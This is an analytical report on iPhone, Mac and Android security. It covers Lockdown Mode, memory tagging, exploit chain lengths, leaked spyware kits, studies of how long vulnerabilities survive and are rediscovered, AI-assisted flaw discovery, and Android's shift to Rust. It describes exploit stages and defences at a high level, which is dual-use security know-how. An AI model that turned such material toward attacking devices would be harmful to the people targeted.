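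Lockdown Mode has a good record, though the evidence is limited. In April 2023 Citizen Lab reviewed three zero-click exploit chains that NSO's customers had used in 2022. It knew of no case in which one of them, PWNYOURHOME, had succeeded against a phone with Lockdown Mode on. Some targets received warnings of attempted break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), an analysis of an iPhone exploit kit, found that the kit stopped as soon as it detected Lockdown Mode.

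This doesn't prove that the setting can't be broken. Few people use it, and a spyware customer who tries an expensive exploit on a protected phone risks exposing the exploit. The Coruna kit also stopped when the user was browsing in private mode, which does little to block an attack, so its developers may have wanted to avoid careful users. Targets are still safer when attackers give up, whatever the reason.

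### Protecting the phone's memory

Pegasus in 2016 depended on memory-safety flaws, and so did most of the exploit chains that followed. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes several stages in which the company tried to make these flaws less useful to attackers. In 2018, Apple's chips began to check a cryptographic signature on some of the addresses that tell a program which code to run next, which made it harder for an attacker to divert the program. In 2021, iOS 15 began to sort the memory of the operating system's core by purpose, to make it harder for an attacker to put one kind of data where the system expects another. iOS 17 did the same for other programs.

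Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple announced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, adds a hardware check on memory access. The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program can use the block only with the matching tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a program that writes past the end of its block fails the check. The phone also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so old references to it stop working. In either case the hardware blocks the access, and the system can shut down the program and record the event.

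The underlying design, from the chip company Arm, has 16 possible tags, so an attacker would guess one correctly about 6% of the time and two in a row about 0.4% of the time. Each wrong guess would crash something and leave a trace, which is a serious problem for spyware whose value depends on secrecy. Attackers therefore try to learn the tags instead, and Apple put much of its effort into preventing this.

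Apple's own attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. It took real exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones and tried to rebuild them for phones with the new protection, replacing flaws that no longer worked with new ones. The team could not rebuild any chain it tried, and Apple's published results cover six of them. The team also tested the recent flaws it thought most likely to survive the protection. A few did, but Apple judged them too unreliable to build an attack on.

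This is the most direct evidence that a protection made iPhones harder to hack, since it compares the same attacks with and without the protection. But Apple chose the exploit chains, ran the tests and had a new phone to sell. A spyware company with a large contract at stake may also try harder than Apple employees rebuilding old attacks. The hardware tag check works only on devices with the newest chips, so most iPhones in use in 2026 lacked it, though Apple said it would give older iPhones as many of the software improvements as it could.

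### Five days on a Mac

Three researchers at Calif, a small security company, built an exploit that worked on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, which has the same protection. They used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April 2026, Dion Blazakis joined on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tools, and the exploit worked by 1 May. Calif described it as the first public exploit of its kind to work despite the new protection.

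Calif's local exploit used two flaws in macOS 26.4.1 to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the Mac. The team did not show a way into the Mac from outside, and it did not attack an iPhone. An iPhone attacker usually starts inside a sandbox, after a malicious message or web page, and has to escape from it before reaching the stage where Calif began. macOS and iOS share much of their core, so parts of the method might carry over.

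The researchers were also far from typical. Blazakis co-wrote *The iOS Hacker's Handbook*, a standard book on the subject, and had just left Apple, according to an April post by Calif (2026). By the team's account, Mythos found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, and it helped throughout the development of the exploit, but getting past the new protection required human experts.

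Apple has since confirmed the flaws by fixing them in macOS 26.6. In *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) reported that it took about five days to go from finding the flaws to a polished exploit, and that Calif had sent Apple 38 vulnerabilities since March. They published the two flaws but not their method for exploiting them, and invited others to build an exploit.

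*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt with a weaker model and much less human help. An AI agent using Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, made the technical choices while Suiche mostly reviewed its progress. After five days and 43 hours of active work, the agent could alter the core system's memory but had not gained full control. This is weak evidence that experts are still necessary, because the agent wrote the account itself and worked mainly on a virtual Mac, where it thought one crucial step was harder than on a real machine. Better models than Kimi K3 were also already available.

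Calif sells security services built around AI, so it benefits from a dramatic story. Its exploit still weakens any hope that the protection would keep skilled attackers out for years. The exploit is consistent with Apple's tests, because Apple had conceded that a few flaws would survive, and Calif found two that did. The protection reduces the number of useful flaws, while AI reduces the effort needed to search for the remaining ones. Suppose one flaw in ten was useful before the protection and one in 200 is useful now. An attacker has to find 20 times as many flaws to get a useful one, but if AI cuts the effort of finding each flaw to a twentieth, the total effort is the same as before. Nobody has published real values for these numbers.

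The lack of a remote step may not protect Macs for long. In August, Calif (2026) published two exploits that took full control of a Mac remotely, without logging in, and said the work had taken four hours.

### Longer chains and fewer zero-days

Chains have grown longer. The table counts the exploits an attacker needed to take over a single phone in four well-documented cases.

| Chain | Made public | Way in | Exploits needed for one phone |
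| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trident (Pegasus) | 2016 | Link in a text message | 3 |
| Operation Triangulation | 2023 | iMessage, no click | 4 |
| Coruna, against iOS 16.5 | 2026 | Web page | 5 |
| DarkSword | 2026 | Web page | 5 |

Google's researchers listed 23 exploits in the Coruna kit, but most are alternatives for different versions of iOS. Attacking a newer iPhone running iOS 16.5 took five: one to enter through the browser, one to defeat the signature check introduced in 2018, one to escape the sandbox, one to take over the kernel, and one to defeat a layer that still protects memory after the kernel is compromised. The 2016 iPhone had neither the signature check nor the memory layer, so two of the five exploits exist only because of Apple's hardening.

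Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) lists six flaws, but two of them are alternative ways in for different versions of iOS, so a single attack uses five. That matches Dowd's figure for a modern chain. DarkSword's developers wrote the entire attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages, so they did not have to defeat the part of iOS that stops unapproved programs from running.

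A longer exploit chain is harder to complete as well as to maintain. If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each exploit within a budget, the chance of finding them all is about 13% for three exploits and 3% for five. Real attackers buy and reuse parts, so the true effect is smaller.

Zero-days that attackers are known to have used are a less reliable measure. The security news site BleepingComputer counted 20 in Apple's products in 2023 and six in 2024, and Apple's own notices add up to about nine in 2025. The flaw that Apple patched in late September 2026 was only the second of that year, according to *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). These figures include Macs, and one attack that chains several flaws together can add several to the count. Researchers can also count only the zero-days they detect, so the count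 could fall because security improved or because attackers hid their work better.

The count of two flaws for 2026 does not show how long a flaw had existed or whom attackers could reach with it. Apple described the first as part of an attack on "specific targeted individuals", and IBTimes UK's *Apple iPhone Spyware Warning* (2026) reported that it had been in Apple's software for nearly 20 years. DarkSword used the same flaw. A suspected Russian espionage group planted DarkSword on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it could reach people just by their visiting.

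The second flaw was in CoreGraphics, the component that FORCEDENTRY had exploited five years before. Meta reported it, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, and Calif saw a possible zero-click route to it through WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

### Whom the attackers reach

Spyware has kept getting into iPhones. In June 2025 Citizen Lab reported that customers of another spyware company, Paragon, had infected the iPhones of two European journalists through a zero-click iMessage attack. That August WhatsApp disclosed a flaw in its app that attackers may have combined with a flaw in Apple's image processing in another zero-click attack. A determined government could still break into a particular iPhone in 2025, as it could in 2016.

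Apple replies that such attacks cost millions of dollars and reach very few people, and that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone has ever succeeded. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. WhatsApp said it had warned fewer than 200 users about the August 2025 attack, and a security executive interviewed by SC Media thought the exploitation had been brief. Raising the cost of each attack protects people whom attackers wouldn't spend that much to target, even if it doesn't protect an activist whom a government badly wants to watch.

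The second part was doubtful even when Apple wrote it. The websites that Google exposed in 2019 had attacked every iPhone visitor they could, and Project Zero estimated that the sites received thousands of visitors a week. By the end of 2025, criminals were doing something similar with Coruna.

Google's researchers first caught parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against chosen targets. That summer, the suspected Russian group that later used DarkSword put Coruna on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it targeted only selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China put it on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones from any country. Their malware searched for bank details and the contents of more than a dozen cryptocurrency wallet apps. Underhill (2026),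 in *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones*, put the number of victims in the thousands.

Google's researchers said it was uncertain how the kit spread and suggested a second-hand market in exploits. The security company iVerify believes that the United States built Coruna and that someone leaked or stole it and then resold it (*Coruna Executive Summary*, 2026). The exploits' notes are in native English, which fits that view but is far from proof. Such tools do leak, as when the US contractor's employee sold stolen exploits to Operation Zero.

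The resale makes economic sense. A spy needs an exploit to stay secret, so they use it sparingly. Once a patch has exposed the flaw, secrecy is worth much less, and the owner loses little by selling to someone who will use the exploit on as many people as possible. Coruna's newest entry point was a flaw that Apple had patched in January 2024, yet criminals were still profiting from it almost two years later. They needed only a copy of the exploit, because its original developers had already paid for the research. Counts of zero-days leave out these attacks because the flaws were n-days by then.

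DarkSword spread even faster. From November 2025, Google saw customers of a Turkish spyware vendor, and other groups that were probably working separately, use it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Three of the six flaws it exploited were zero-days when attackers used them. By May 2026, Calif was describing both kits as leaked.

Both kits failed on up-to-date phones. Coruna did not work on anything newer than iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. DarkSword worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, when iOS 26 was already available. Apple's response therefore still protects people who install each new version, but it no longer protects those who fall behind. Their iPhones now resemble the unpatched Windows machines of 2017, except that the user has to visit a website that carries the attack.

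Apple normally expects owners of newer iPhones to move to the latest major version of iOS to stay protected. In response to the attacks, it offered an update for the older iOS 18 to more devices on 1 April 2026, so that phones set to update automatically would be protected from DarkSword (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7*, 2026).

AI could make leaked kits last longer. Google's researchers warned that several groups now have Coruna's techniques and can combine them with newly found flaws. They also suspected that a language model had written some of the comments in the criminals' malware. In April 2026 a researcher at Calif reported that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, had helped take apart an exploit for the iPhone's browser, adapt it to a Mac and write a new variant. If criminals can do the same, they won't have to wait for the next leak to get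 a working chain, and they may be able to attack iPhones that are only a few updates behind.

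## How long vulnerabilities survive in code and in secret

Unlike the leaked iPhone kits, a zero-day also works on up-to-date phones, until someone else finds the flaw and the maker fixes it. How long that takes affects whether years of finding and fixing flaws can leave attackers with too few to exploit.

A flaw can be in the code for far longer than it is held in secret, because its time in the code starts when a programmer introduces it and its time in secret starts only when one party privately discovers it. One of the iPhone flaws that Apple patched in 2026 had been in its software for nearly 20 years, but the attackers may have known about it for only a few months. Somebody could have been using a flaw during its time in secret, but before then everyone had overlooked it.

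### Does fixing flaws use them up?

If a program contains a limited number of flaws, each one a researcher reports leaves fewer for attackers, and discoveries should become rarer as the program ages. *Is finding security holes a good idea* (Rescorla, 2004) found little sign of this decline.

He started from a US government database of published vulnerabilities and kept the programs with the most entries, which left 1,391 flaws. The database did not record when a flaw entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest affected version. He then followed four operating systems over their lives, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, and found no reliable fall in the rate of discovery. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in that rate. Severe flaws ran out no faster than the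 rest.

Discoveries did fall with age when Rescorla pooled all the flaws, but he warned that pooling exaggerated the fall. His data ended in 2003, so a program released in 2000 could not yet have had a five-year-old flaw. Even this exaggerated fall implies slow progress. Defenders would need about 2.8 years to find half of the flaws remaining at any moment. (The paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) Any particular flaw would have about a 22% chance of discovery each year.

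Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion about what a researcher should do with a new flaw. Publishing it along with a patch exposes everyone who is slow to install the patch. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw, in which case a period of secret attacks comes before the public ones. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

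where *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If the secret attacks would do a tenth as much harm as the public ones, *p* has to exceed 91%. Rescorla thought it was far lower, and suggested shifting some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery.

Rescorla conceded that faster patching would strengthen the case for publishing, because it reduces the harm from public attacks. Automatic updates have since sped up patching for many phones and browsers, so his argument is weaker for them than for machines like the health service's in 2017. The value of *p* was also a guess. When a critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, researchers tended to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the question "hasn't received enough study".

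### Old code in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's result on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. They reasoned that if OpenBSD showed no improvement, systems built with less care probably wouldn't either. They dated each flaw by reading the source code's history, because vulnerability databases often leave out older affected versions, which makes flaws look newer than they are.

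The study covered 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the lines in the final version also dated from that first version, so the old code contained roughly its share of the flaws.

Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the reports and estimated that the expected wait between them grew from about 20 days to about 42. The model also estimated that researchers had found 68% of the original flaws, which implies that about 40 remained. Half of the flaws found had taken more than 2.6 years to come to light, and the true median must be longer because the study could not include undiscovered flaws. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment,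 2005) reported a faster decline, based on fewer flaws.

OpenBSD seemed to improve with age, but only slowly. However, nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, and reports also fall when researchers lose interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla and Tomcat the number of people submitting security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That doesn't settle which caused which, but it is a reason not to treat a falling count as proof that flaws are running out.

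*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, supports the original finding. It covers OpenBSD to 2020 and the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020, before AI models began searching Firefox for vulnerabilities. Both became less vulnerable, but developers did not necessarily write safer code than before, so the improvement may come more from fixing old mistakes than from avoiding new ones.

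### What the age of a flaw can mean

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how old flaws were when they were fixed, which they considered less sensitive to search effort than a count of discoveries. They studied 5,914 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in 11 open-source projects, using a program that worked back from each fix through the project's change history to estimate when the flaw was introduced. These estimates can be badly wrong for individual flaws but still accurate on average, which the researchers checked using 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known.

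The average flaw had been in the code for about four years. Flaws averaged about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts connections for much of the web. Rescorla's pooled curve, drawn from different programs two decades earlier, also has an average of four years.

The ages roughly followed an exponential curve, in which a flaw's chance of discovery in the coming year is the same however old it is. With an average of four years, about 8% of flaws last more than ten years and about one in 850 lasts more than 27. Some very old flaws are therefore normal in a large enough set.

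Fuzzers are tools that feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it crash. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the introduction of fuzzers had not significantly reduced the lifetimes of memory-related flaws.

The average age of the flaws fixed each year had been rising, which is not necessarily bad news. Suppose a project fixes 100 flaws a year, half of them one year old and half nine years old, for an average age of five. The table shows three hypothetical ways for that average to rise to 6.3 years.

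| What changes | Newer flaws fixed | Older flaws fixed | Average age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50, aged 1 year | 50, aged 9 years | 5.0 years |
| Programmers introduce fewer flaws | 25, aged 1 year | 50, aged 9 years | 6.3 years |
| Researchers search old code better | 50, aged 1 year | 100, aged 9 years | 6.3 years |
| Researchers find new flaws more slowly | 50, aged 3.7 years | 50, aged 9 years | 6.3 years |

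Only the last change is bad for security. In the real data, Alexopoulos and colleagues attributed the rise mainly to the ageing of the code as a whole. They also found that vulnerable code was shorter-lived than ordinary code and that the gap was widening in some projects, which they took as a possible sign of maturity. If old flaws do become rarer over time, making new code safe brings the biggest gain. Google has followed this reasoning with Android.

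A flaw's age also depends partly on how its start is defined. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, another large study, found that a vulnerability took at least four separate code changes, on average, before it was complete. Half of those flaws then went unfixed for more than a year.

### A private stock of zero-days

Zero-day owners seldom share their records, but RAND, an American policy research organisation, obtained some from a private group it code-named BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) analyses 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016. Another 20 to 30 were too sensitive to release.

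For each exploit, RAND looked for three dates: when the group decided the flaw was worth developing, when it first had a reliable exploit, and when an outsider made the flaw public, if that had happened. The time between the first and last dates is how long the flaw stayed secret. Three analysts each spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw looking for public traces, including in old mailing lists. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public in March 2016.

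Nobody knows how long those survivors will last, but leaving them out of the average would make secret flaws look shorter-lived than they are. A survival curve includes each flaw for as long as its status is known. Suppose a group holds five secret flaws. Outsiders publish three of them, after one, three and six years. The other two are still secret when the records end, one after two years and one after eight.

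- At year one, one of five flaws becomes public, so 80% survive.
- By year three the group has records for only three flaws. One of them becomes public, so the surviving share falls by a third, to 53%.
- At year six, one of the remaining two becomes public, and the share falls to 27%.

The three published flaws lasted an average of only 3.3 years, but the chance of lasting beyond three years on the curve is 53%, because the curve also includes the two flaws that stayed secret.

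In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 conference talk on the RAND study she co-wrote, Ablon reported that the flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. More than 70% of the exploits took a month or less to develop, so the group could expect years of use, on average, from a few weeks of work. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of product had a statistically detectable effect on how long a flaw stayed secret, though the sample was too small to rule one out. New defences that software makers introduced in about 2007 did lead the group to switch from exploiting one kind of memory overflow to another.

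RAND also calculated a collision rate, the share of secret flaws that outsiders found and published within a given period. It was 0.87% for 90 days, 5.7% for a year and 40% for the full 14 years.

The yearly rate doesn't fit well with the average life of 6.9 years, because if outsiders exposed 5.7% of the stock every year, the average secret vulnerability would last about 17 years. RAND's method explains at least part of the gap. RAND took the median of its yearly results, so a few years with many exposures barely affect the figure. New vulnerabilities also joined the stock during each year, and some had been there for only weeks when RAND counted the losses. The survival curve gives a better estimate of how long a single secret lasts, although only 61% of the records had dates complete enough for it.

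Both figures probably understate how often two parties find the same flaw. RAND could see a collision only if the second finder published the flaw, which a rival spy agency wouldn't do. RAND assumed that public discoveries resemble those by adversaries, but calls this assumption weak. A critique published by the think tank BASIC also called 5.7% too low. It added that the median life was 5.07 years and that RAND should have started counting when an exploit was ready to use. Most exploits took a month or less to build, so starting the count then would make little difference.

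### The Harvard figure

*Taking Stock* (2017), a Harvard study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated a much higher rediscovery rate than RAND did. Of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chromium, Android and OpenSSL, it estimated that two or more parties independently discovered 15% to 20% within a year. For Android, rediscovery reached about 20% within 90 days, compared with RAND's 0.87%.

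Much of the difference comes from the data each team had. The Harvard team used software makers' records, in which a second report of the same flaw shows up as a duplicate even if neither finder goes public. RAND could count a second discovery only when one party kept the flaw secret and another published it.

The studies also covered different software. All four Harvard products attract many researchers, a lot of whom hope for a bounty and use similar tools. BUSBY's flaws were in products from 64 makers, some of which few people would have bothered to search. The Harvard measurement also begins when someone first reports a flaw, so it includes all those that were easy to find, while RAND's stock accumulated old flaws that everyone else had already missed.

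The rate varies by target. An exploit for an iPhone or a popular browser is probably closer to the Harvard figure, and one for an obscure industrial controller closer to RAND's. The Harvard study could underestimate how often two parties find the same flaw, because a fix ends the period in which anyone else can find it.

### What the rate means for a stockpile

Suppose an agency holds 100 secret zero-days, finds no more, and loses a fixed fraction *c* of the remainder to rediscovery each year (the collision rate). After *t* years, it has 100 × (1 − *c*)^*t* left.

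| Yearly collision rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94 | 89 | 75 |
| 20% (top of the Harvard range) | 80 | 64 | 33 |
| 50% (invented, for intense AI searching) | 50 | 25 | 3 |

RAND's survival curve implies that slightly fewer than 75 would remain after two years, which is lower than the figure of 89, even though RAND's study made secret vulnerabilities look the most durable.

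To keep 100 flaws, the agency has to replace about six a year at an annual loss rate of 5.7% and 50 a year at 50%, so a stockpile is cheaper to maintain when flaws last longer. In a later study of a US cyber-weapons programme, RAND estimated that keeping at least five weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide because it is uncertain how long vulnerabilities last and how complex the weapons are. The same study found that mobile phones received minor updates every 20 days on average and industrial control systems every 178 days. Since an update can break an exploit without fixing the flaw, a phone exploit is likely to need more upkeep than one for an industrial control system, even if both flaws stay secret equally long.

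The rediscovery rate also affects whether a government should keep a flaw or report it, which the US government weighs in a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose if rediscovery were rare enough and flaws lasted long enough. Ablon offered two possible explanations for why flaws last long and are rarely rediscovered. They may be so plentiful that reporting one barely protects anyone, or so hard to find that others are unlikely to come across the same one. Either would favour keeping the flaw. But she also noted that any chance of someone else finding it may be too risky.

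Rescorla's inequality gives the conditions under which publishing a flaw is justified, assuming the worst case in which any rediscoverer is an attacker. If the chance of rediscovery over the next year is 5.7%, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones. If it is 50%, they need only do more harm than public ones. A flaw in a power grid's control software could plausibly meet the second condition, because a secret attack on it could do great damage and the software's few owners could patch quickly after a warning.

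A high collision rate doesn't show who else is finding the flaws. If the other finders are mostly the software maker's own staff, the flaw will soon be fixed whatever the government does, so keeping it secret gains little. If they are mostly foreign spies, secrecy leaves the country's own networks open to attack. In both cases, a government gives up less by reporting the flaw than it would have when secrets lasted seven years.

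### Flaws that outlived decades of review

In 2026 Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model search widely used software for vulnerabilities, giving it the source code and a short instruction. Live in the Future's *An AI Found a 27-Year-Old Bug That Every Human Missed* summarised the results. The oldest published flaw, at 27 years, was in OpenBSD and let an attacker remotely crash any connected machine. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, let an attacker take full control of a file server, and the model wrote the exploit itself. FFmpeg, a video program that researchers had fuzzed very heavily, had a 16-year-old flaw.

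The FFmpeg flaw shows how much a vulnerability's age depends on when counting starts. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, but the flaw became exploitable only after a change in 2010. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first change that contributed to a flaw, so by their rule this one could be 23 years old.

The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, at roughly $300 to $1,000 for each significant one. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but that figure is misleading because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

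The OpenBSD flaw dates from 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. In the second half of their study, almost four years, people reported only 28 of the system's original flaws. One AI search found several dozen in the current version, although the two sets may differ in severity. So reports probably fell in the early 2000s because flaws were becoming hard to find with the methods of the time, not because few were left. When a better method appears, whoever uses it first can again find many flaws in old code.

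Anthropic had held back more than 99% of its findings while makers worked on fixes, and the published flaws may well have been chosen for their age, so they don't give an average lifetime for flaws that AI finds. They also don't show how long anyone had secretly known about a flaw. A spy agency may have known about the OpenBSD flaw for years, or nobody may have known.

The lifetime and collision studies all used flaws from before such searches. To update them, researchers would need to know how often two companies' models find the same flaw when they search the same program separately. Apple credited both Anthropic and OpenAI in a single iPhone update, which shows that the two companies' tools search the same code, but not how much their findings overlap.

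That overlap would also help answer Rescorla's question. If one model finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the second model has found 40% of the first model's flaws. If the searches are independent, it has probably found about 40% of all the flaws too, so the program has about 200. Together the models have found 140 different flaws, which leaves about 60. If only four flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 2,000, and fixing every flaw that either model found would barely help.

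Models are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Many learned from similar public code and may search the same places first, which would make the total number of vulnerabilities look smaller than it is. Rescorla earlier suggested something similar about human researchers, who might keep rediscovering the obvious flaws while leaving many others almost untouched.

A stockpile could then shrink quickly at first, then much more slowly. Suppose that 60 of the agency's 100 flaws are easy for AI models to find and have a collision rate of 50%, while the other 40 stay at 5.7%. The agency loses 32 flaws in the first year and has 51 left after two. In the third year it loses only about 19% of those, because most are now flaws that the models tend to miss. An agency whose secrets had become half-days in d'Antoine's sense could still have a core of long-lived ones that defenders using the same models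 would be unlikely to find.

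## Android and the removal of memory-unsafe code

Fixing old flaws improves security slowly if programmers keep adding new ones. Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android, its phone operating system, in languages that prevent memory-safety flaws. These flaws had been the largest source of Android vulnerabilities since the first release, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*.

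### How a language can prevent a flaw

In C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves. A program might set aside space for a name of 100 letters and receive one of 120. Unless the code checks the length, the last 20 letters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may be data that controls what the program does. This error is called an out-of-bounds write. In another common error, the use-after-free, a program gives up a block of memory but keeps a reference to it. If the program uses that reference after other data fills the block, it treats the new data as the old, and an attacker who chose the new data can control the program.

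Java and Kotlin, the usual languages for Android apps, avoid both errors by managing memory automatically. This makes programs slower and gives programmers less control over the hardware, so the lowest layers of Android stayed in C and C++. Rust offers similar control with far less risk. Each piece of data in a Rust program has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code in which a borrowed reference could outlive the data. It also rejects code that could change data while another part is using it. Where the compiler can't check a length in advance, the program checks it while running and stops rather than write past the end.

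Some work, such as controlling hardware, needs operations that the Rust compiler can't verify. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for checking them. They often make mistakes, according to *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026), which cites a collection of more than 900 known vulnerabilities in public Rust code. The compiler also can't check whether a program asks for a password when it should.

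### Why only new code has to change

Android contains a great deal of C and C++, and Google (2024) argued that most of it can stay. Google observed that flaws cluster in code that programmers have recently written or changed. Alexopoulos and colleagues had found that the flaws in any one piece of code then decline roughly exponentially as people find and fix them. If the average flaw lasts *L* years, new code has *e*^(5/*L*) times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. The ratio is 7.4 for an *L* of 2.5 years, which is typical of Google's projects, and 3.4 for an *L* of about four years, the average in Alexopoulos and colleagues' study. The total number of memory flaws therefore falls once new code stops adding them, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

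Suppose a system gains 100 memory flaws a year, and people find and fix a third of those present each year, which roughly matches an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. The number of flaws left at the end of each year settles at 200. The system's owner could move new code to Rust over four years, cutting the flaws added each year to 75, 50, 25 and then zero. Or the owner could rewrite all the old code at once, removing its 200 flaws, but keep writing new code in C++.

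| End of year | Flaws left if only new code changes | Flaws left if only old code changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 183 | 67 |
| 2 | 156 | 111 |
| 3 | 120 | 141 |
| 4 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 53 | 174 |

The rewrite takes much more work, yet its advantage disappears by the third year. Google's own simulation was more realistic, assuming a code base that doubles every six years and a ten-year switch to memory-safe code. Memory flaws still fell sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown, because so much of that code was old.

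### Android's record since 2019

Google counts the flaws listed in its Android security bulletins, which regularly report what it has fixed. The first two columns of figures come from Google (2022), Google's 2024 article and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The last column is calculated from them.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
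| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2023 | slightly more than in 2022 | lower than in 2022 | – |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | – | below 20% | – |

The falling share of memory flaws slightly overstates the improvement, because other flaws roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. But the number of memory flaws still fell by 84% in five years. Fading interest among researchers can't easily explain that drop, because it should have reduced discoveries of both kinds.

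The change of language probably doesn't explain the whole decline in memory flaws. If Android had gained no new ones after 2019, and existing flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 67 by 2022 and 30 by 2024. The actual counts were nearly as low, at 85 and 36, although programmers were still adding C++. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version with most of its new code in memory-safe languages. During this period Google also added tools that catch memory errors or make them harder to exploit, and it suggested in 2024 that this work had helped. Google had argued earlier that other projects used the same tools without seeing such a shift, so the languages presumably matter a lot, but the record isn't enough to separate the two effects.

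Rust and C++ can be compared more directly. By November 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for Android's C and C++. The difference is 5,000-fold, though Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x". A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if the Rust code had nine more flaws, its vulnerability density would be 500 times lower than that of C and C++.

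The unsafe blocks have also had fewer memory flaws than critics feared. They make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, which would contain about 200 memory flaws if they were as bad as C. The one near-miss was a buffer overflow in an image-handling component. Android's standard memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory, would have turned the overflow into a crash. Google is still trying to get all phone makers to use that allocator.

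Vander Stoep adds that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He works on Android at Google, so he is not neutral, but if he is right, this is a rare kind of hardening that saves the defender money. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, counted the decline in Android's memory flaws among the signs that software was becoming more secure, a more hopeful view than Healey held in 2021.

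The 2026 bulletins are harder to interpret. Google fixed one Android flaw in January, none in February and 129 in March, according to Lifeboat's *Google Confirms CVE-2026–21385 in Qualcomm Android Component Exploited* (2026). The October updates patched 25 flaws, according to Arghire's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the November updates patched 216, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026). Because Google releases fixes in uneven batches and the lists include chip makers' flaws, the totals don't show what share of the flaws involve memory safety.

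Memory errors remain among the worst flaws in Android. The most prominent flaw in November's coverage was an out-of-bounds write in a C++ file that decodes video frames, and an attacker could exploit it without the user doing anything. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) describes a similar error in a decoder for MPEG-2, a video format from the 1990s, among the 85 flaws fixed in an Android 17 update on 1 December. Google knew of no attacks using the flaws in either release.

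### Where the attackers went

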